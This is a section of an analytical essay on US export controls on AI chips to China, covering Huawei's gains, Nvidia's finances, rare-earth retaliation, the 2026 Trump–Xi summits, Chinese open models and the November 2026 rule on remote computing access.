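### Chinese chips in 2026

Chinese chips now hold more than half of their home market for AI chips, Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of shipments of AI chips for Chinese data centres fell to 34%, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

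Huawei's software has improved faster than the defenders expected. In early 2025, industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek thought Huawei's chips and software were years away from being a workable alternative to Nvidia's. By December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 to serve a substantial part of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. In a two-hour sample, half of all requests started receiving an answer within 277 milliseconds. This work is inference, which means running a finished model for users, and Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. But Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, the essay's prediction of a full Chinese chip industry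 will look much more plausible.

Production estimates support the defenders of the controls. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia, and that Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950. From these figures, they calculate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia that year, and they expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows.

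Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one large site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Ascend chips that power would run. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range is about 12%. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

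Comparing the largest sites probably exaggerates the national gap, because China may spread its chips across more sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%.

Some of China's apparent chip output relied on processor dies made in Taiwan. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for shell companies acting for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, and about a quarter of the units failed in assembly, so this supply was enough for roughly 750,000 working chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of them by the end of March 2026. If both figures are right, most of the chips sold could have contained TSMC's dies.

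Chinese companies also rent a great deal of foreign computing, which the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is meant to restrict. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the amount at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year. Huawei's entire 2026 output is less than that, by Somala and Bye's figures. So China has become much more self-reliant in the chips it buys, but less so in the computing it uses.

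### The effect on American chip companies

The essay's financial prediction looks wrong so far. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, and its research spending more than doubled. Chan and colleagues did not foresee how much the rest of the world would spend on AI chips. Nvidia also kept selling to China, where its revenue was $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

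The controls did cost Nvidia money. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly on unsold stock, after the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. But CSIS points out that TSMC could not make enough Nvidia chips to meet demand, so each one that did not go to China could go to another customer, usually an American one. Once supply catches up with demand, losing Chinese buyers will cost Nvidia much more.

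Other chip companies have done less well than Nvidia, but the controls explain little of the difference. Intel's research spending fell from $17.5 billion in 2022 to $16.5 billion in 2024. During that time it was losing customers to AMD and falling behind TSMC in manufacturing, while China remained its largest market. Qualcomm, which earns 60% of its revenue in China according to the essay, raised its research spending from $8.2 billion to $8.9 billion between its 2022 and 2024 financial years.

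The essay's more serious worry is that money Chinese companies once paid to Nvidia now funds research at Huawei, which could eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. That has not happened yet. In September 2026 Huawei shelved the global launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

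### Would it have happened anyway?

One way to estimate how much the controls have contributed to Chinese self-reliance is to compare the products they cover with similar ones they do not. China became the leading maker of batteries and electric cars, and greatly expanded its production of older chips, without an American ban on any of them. If its AI chips have progressed no faster than those industries did, Beijing's industrial policy is enough to explain that. The controls probably helped if AI chips have progressed faster despite the shortage of chipmaking machines. Nobody has yet made this comparison carefully, and it would be difficult because AI chips are much harder to make than batteries.

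Between October 2022 and October 2023, Chinese buyers knew that the US government was willing to cut them off, yet they bought Nvidia's modified chips in very large numbers. Some of this was stockpiling, but fear of a ban did not by itself turn them into Huawei customers.

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a much better chip than the H20, was close to a test of what happens when bans are lifted. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, opposed the sales and calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If American bans alone had driven Chinese companies to Huawei, many should have gone back to Nvidia once they could. But by then Beijing was promoting Chinese chips, and companies needed official approval to import Nvidia's,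 as China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) explains.

Mahbubani could argue that the bans taught Beijing never to depend on American chips again, while a defender of the controls could reply that Beijing always meant to push Nvidia out once Huawei's chips were good enough. We could tell which explanation is right by seeing what Chinese companies buy when neither government interferes. The closest case was the market before October 2022, when they overwhelmingly chose Nvidia, so the essay is probably right that they would have kept buying American chips for longer without the bans.

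## Retaliation, isolation and rival technology blocs

Mahbubani also objects to the restrictions' effects outside the chip industry. He argues that Washington ignored China's power to retaliate, that the United States will isolate itself rather than China, and that separate technology systems will leave everyone worse off.

### China's hold on critical minerals

Chips, batteries and weapons need critical minerals such as gallium, germanium and rare earths, and China dominates the processing that turns ores into usable materials. Chan and colleagues wrote that American officials had acted "without factoring in China's capacity to retaliate". They said China had a near monopoly in processing more than ten materials, including magnesium, tungsten and graphite, and dominated the refining of lithium, cobalt, nickel and copper.

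The United States has deposits of many of these materials, but Chan and colleagues estimated that building the mines and processing plants alone would take at least three to five years. They thought it might be impossible to find skilled workers and get permits for such toxic work. In the meantime, China could decide who received its materials, and would probably keep them from American technology and defence companies.

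China had made its first move in July 2023, when it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. The essay calls this a ban, but China banned sales to the United States only in December 2024, a day after the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on the two metals would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of its output. The December ban also covered antimony, which American buyers still got through Thailand and Mexico.

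China's restrictions on rare earths did more damage. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. A magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week. In October, ten days after the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, China claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths. The United States controls foreign chips made with American tools in much the same way.

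### The Busan truce and the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the April licensing requirements. The United States cut tariffs and suspended the rule on subsidiaries. In July it had lifted new restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments. The reversals on subsidiaries and software are the best evidence for Mahbubani's argument about retaliation, because American officials had long insisted that security controls were not negotiable.

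Mahbubani goes too far in suggesting that nobody in Washington had thought about the dependence on Chinese rare earths. A Biden administration review warned of it in 2021, and the Pentagon was already paying for some American processing, though the government did too little. China imposed the April 2025 export licences, which did the most harm, in response to tariffs rather than chip controls.

The estimate of three to five years looks reasonable, or even optimistic. More than three years after the essay, the United States "remains heavily dependent on China" for rare earths and processed minerals, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The Pentagon did not make its largest investment, in the mining company MP Materials, until July 2025, and the company planned to open its main new magnet plant in 2028. Japan started earlier, after China cut off its rare earth supply in 2010, and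 took about a decade to reduce China's share from roughly 90% to 60%.

But the essay treats minerals and chips inconsistently. Chan and colleagues expect American chip bans to push China to make its own chips, yet they do not expect Chinese mineral bans to push America to process its own minerals. Refining rare earths is dirty and often unprofitable, but it is much easier than building an EUV machine. If bans speed up self-reliance, China also loses some of its advantage each time it cuts off supplies.

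Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the earlier meetings extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The Shenzhen meeting ended without a further extension. China's official account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once.

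China's control of minerals has not stopped the US from imposing new curbs, however. A new American rule on AI chips came into force on the day the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Beijing has promised to retaliate against such curbs, and analysts expect the leaders to discuss extending the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, expects supply chains to become the main area of conflict (*The chip war’s next battleground*, The Straits Times, 2026).

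### Is the United States isolating itself?

In August 2023, Mahbubani told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that containment would fail because China is more integrated with the world than the United States is. More countries trade with China than with America, he said, whereas during the Cold War more traded with America than with the Soviet Union. He predicted that a US attempt to isolate China would therefore isolate the US. He added that the Biden administration had expected many countries to join its effort but had found even close allies unenthusiastic.

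Mahbubani is right about trade. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that about 70% of economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023. But total trade is a poor guide to which countries will help restrict China's access to chips, because few countries make the machines needed to produce them. The Netherlands and Japan introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, even though China is Japan's largest trading partner. Washington could block most of China's access to the best machines with the help of those two governments.

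Since December 2025 the United States has also led Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI equipment. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Mahbubani had told Global Times that India was too big to become an American ally. The declaration is not binding, so joining did not make India an ally, but India would be unlikely to have joined if it feared being associated with an isolated America.

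Members still have reason not to rely only on the United States. In July 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who devised the group, defended brief curbs on foreign access to two models from the American AI company Anthropic, saying the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep ...* (2026). A government that builds its services on American AI now has to consider that Washington might cut off its access.

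Southeast Asian countries mostly try to deal with both the US and China. Mahbubani says Singapore and its neighbours must keep a "delicate balance", Toh reports in *As US and China play the Great Game, Singapore’s prospects remain bright*. The two countries are competing for AI partnerships in the region, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

The Gulf states want American chips and Chinese business. Trump agreed in May 2025 to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy advanced chips, and both are building large data centres for them. Dent (2026) writes in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that both countries also keep close ties with China, and that the Saudis work with American and Chinese technology companies. The Emirati company G42 publicly renounced its Chinese links after the Biden administration called it a security risk. It gave up its Chinese partners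 because it could not get comparable chips anywhere else, a choice that is hard to explain by trade volumes.

The evidence for Mahbubani's prediction is stronger on reputation. *When Xi Meets Trump, He Should Say Thank You* (McFaul, 2026) cites a Pew survey from July showing that people in many countries traditionally allied with the United States now view China more favourably than the United States. But McFaul, a political scientist and former American ambassador to Russia, blames the war with Iran and Trump's threats against allies for this. His explanation does not include chip controls, so the survey is weak evidence that containment is isolating America.

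### The spread of Chinese AI models

Chinese companies release many of their best AI models openly, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found in November 2025 that Chinese models had made up 17% of downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American ones. American companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration is considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

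Choyleva (2026) writes in *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* that wide use of AI may matter more to Asia than who has the smartest model. The Chinese political scientist Zheng Yongnian argued in August 2026 that China's open, cheap models suit developing countries and that exclusive chip alliances are unlikely to succeed. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because people hardly use many of the models they download and companies often run Chinese models on Nvidia chips. Still, export controls can do little about software that anyone can copy. The United States has kept its allies' support for restrictions on chipmaking machines but has not stopped other countries, or its own companies, from using Chinese AI.

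### Does a technology split leave everyone worse off?

A technology bloc is a group of countries that share suppliers, standards and rules and are cut off from those of a rival group. In *The Lose-Lose Tech War* (2022), Mahbubani and Tony Chan, a mathematician who was then president of a Saudi science university, argued that the US-China technology rivalry would leave both countries and the world worse off. They accepted that competition is unavoidable and sometimes useful, but objected to comprehensive efforts by each side to derail the other. They thought science and technology, especially for climate change, was the best area in which to start cooperating again.

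Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2023 that a severe split in world trade could cost up to 7% of global output, and that adding a technology split could raise the loss to 8–12% in some countries. The actual separation is far milder. Zheng notes that US-China trade was still worth $550 billion last year and concludes that decoupling is hard to achieve. But the total was about $760 billion in 2022 by Chinese customs figures, so it has fallen by more than a quarter.

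In the 2023 essay, Chan and colleagues also warned that "parallel development and unilateral regulation" create safety risks, and gave AI and nuclear technology as examples of "potential doomsday technologies". They did not explain how, but one plausible explanation is that two countries that cannot see each other's work may each assume the other is ahead and cut back on safety testing, while neither can make rules for the other's laboratories.

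This is a good argument for talking to China about AI, but a much weaker one for selling it chips. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost entirely separate technology industries, yet they agreed to set up a hotline and limit nuclear weapons. In November 2024, with chip controls in place, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ng reports that the 2026 summits produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. A defender of the controls could add that a large American lead would give American developers more time for safety work. That depends on those developers choosing to slow down, which nobody can guarantee.

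Other countries have an interest in this too. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, points out that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily give other countries more say.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026 the controls mostly applied to the chips themselves. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one in a foreign data centre, such as one in Malaysia, and use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new rule would stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way.

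Under the rule, companies need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas Chinese companies reportedly rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between them. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

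The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying American-owned companies. It formally repeals most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden plan to license advanced chips worldwide, which the Trump administration never enforced.

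This extends the split to third countries. A Malaysian operator with a large Chinese customer may now have to seek American permission, drop the customer or serve it with chips the rule does not cover. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating computing for Chinese customers from the rest. Huawei would be the obvious supplier for those customers, but it cannot yet meet demand in China. The rule should therefore reduce China's computing capacity in the short run, though it gives Huawei a ready market abroad in the long run. Enforcement will be difficult. Dent notes that data centres will have to verify who owns their customers, including those that rent through intermediaries.

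### Mahbubani's alternative

Chan and colleagues recommend "surgically removing specific national security threats" while focusing on keeping America innovative. They want the United States to keep welcoming Chinese scientists and to work with China on clean energy and on diseases such as cancer, sharing data and clinical trials. They would also revive the high-level dialogues that the Bush and Obama administrations held and Trump ended, and add one for leading scientists from both countries. These talks would begin with shared problems such as climate change and pandemics, then expand as trust grew.

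In *A bipolar world is taking shape*, Tan (2026) reports that Xi proposed regular military dialogue and better crisis communication during his September visit to Washington. In November, Mahbubani and Li Li called for wider coordination on global problems in The Straits Times, but other Asian countries may doubt that two great powers would limit themselves to that. In *What a Sino-American G2 would mean for Asian security*, Chellaney (2026) calls the idea of a US-China G2 highly unstable and thinks it could leave one power dominant in Asia. Brookings describes it as a bargain between strongmen that serves narrow national interests.

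The larger difficulty is deciding which threats to remove. The essay doesn't specify whether advanced AI chips would count among them, and the same chip can help design a cancer drug or a weapon. Without that detail, "surgical" measures could be almost the same as Sullivan's "small yard and high fence".

### The objection that engagement failed

Many American policymakers think the United States already tried something like this for nearly fifty years. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who later held senior posts under Biden, argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs in 2018 that Washington had put too much faith in its power to shape China, which had "pursued its own course".

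Chan and colleagues reply that whether engagement worked depends on its purpose. If it was meant to change China's political system, it failed, and they call that goal "an act of remarkable hubris". If it was meant to make China a more responsible power, they think it may well have succeeded. They cite a study by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy and several partners, which found that engagement had changed Chinese behaviour on climate change, public health and financial stability. Susan Thornton, the former State Department official who oversaw the study, said that "China follows through on its commitments".

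The study is a fair answer to the claim that engagement achieved nothing. But China had its own reasons to want clean air and stable banks, and the controls are a response to its military build-up and theft of technology, where engagement has a worse record. In 2015 Xi said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but it later put missiles there. He also agreed that year not to support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw such attacks fall for a while, then rise again.

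### Selective decoupling

In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) proposes a middle course. He rejects total decoupling for many of Mahbubani's reasons: it would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years, and developing countries would not give up cheap Chinese cars, AI models or loans. He points out that the West could not isolate the much smaller Russian economy after the invasion of Ukraine. He also thinks trade gives China more to lose from attacking Taiwan.

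McFaul would nevertheless stop selling China the most advanced AI chips. He concedes much of Mahbubani's criticism, that the chip controls led Beijing to spend more on its own industry and to retaliate, but he thinks the controls are worth it. The two therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous it would be for China's armed forces to have advanced AI.

The middle course may be hard to hold. Since 2022 the controls have spread from the best chips to weaker ones, to memory and now to rented computing, usually because Chinese companies had found a way round the previous rule. McFaul himself wants to end all research collaboration and investment that helps modernise China's armed forces, and he says American companies cannot assist Chinese breakthroughs in AI or quantum computing. But Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025 and dropped the plan for worldwide licensing, so an administration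 that wants to keep the restrictions narrow can do so.
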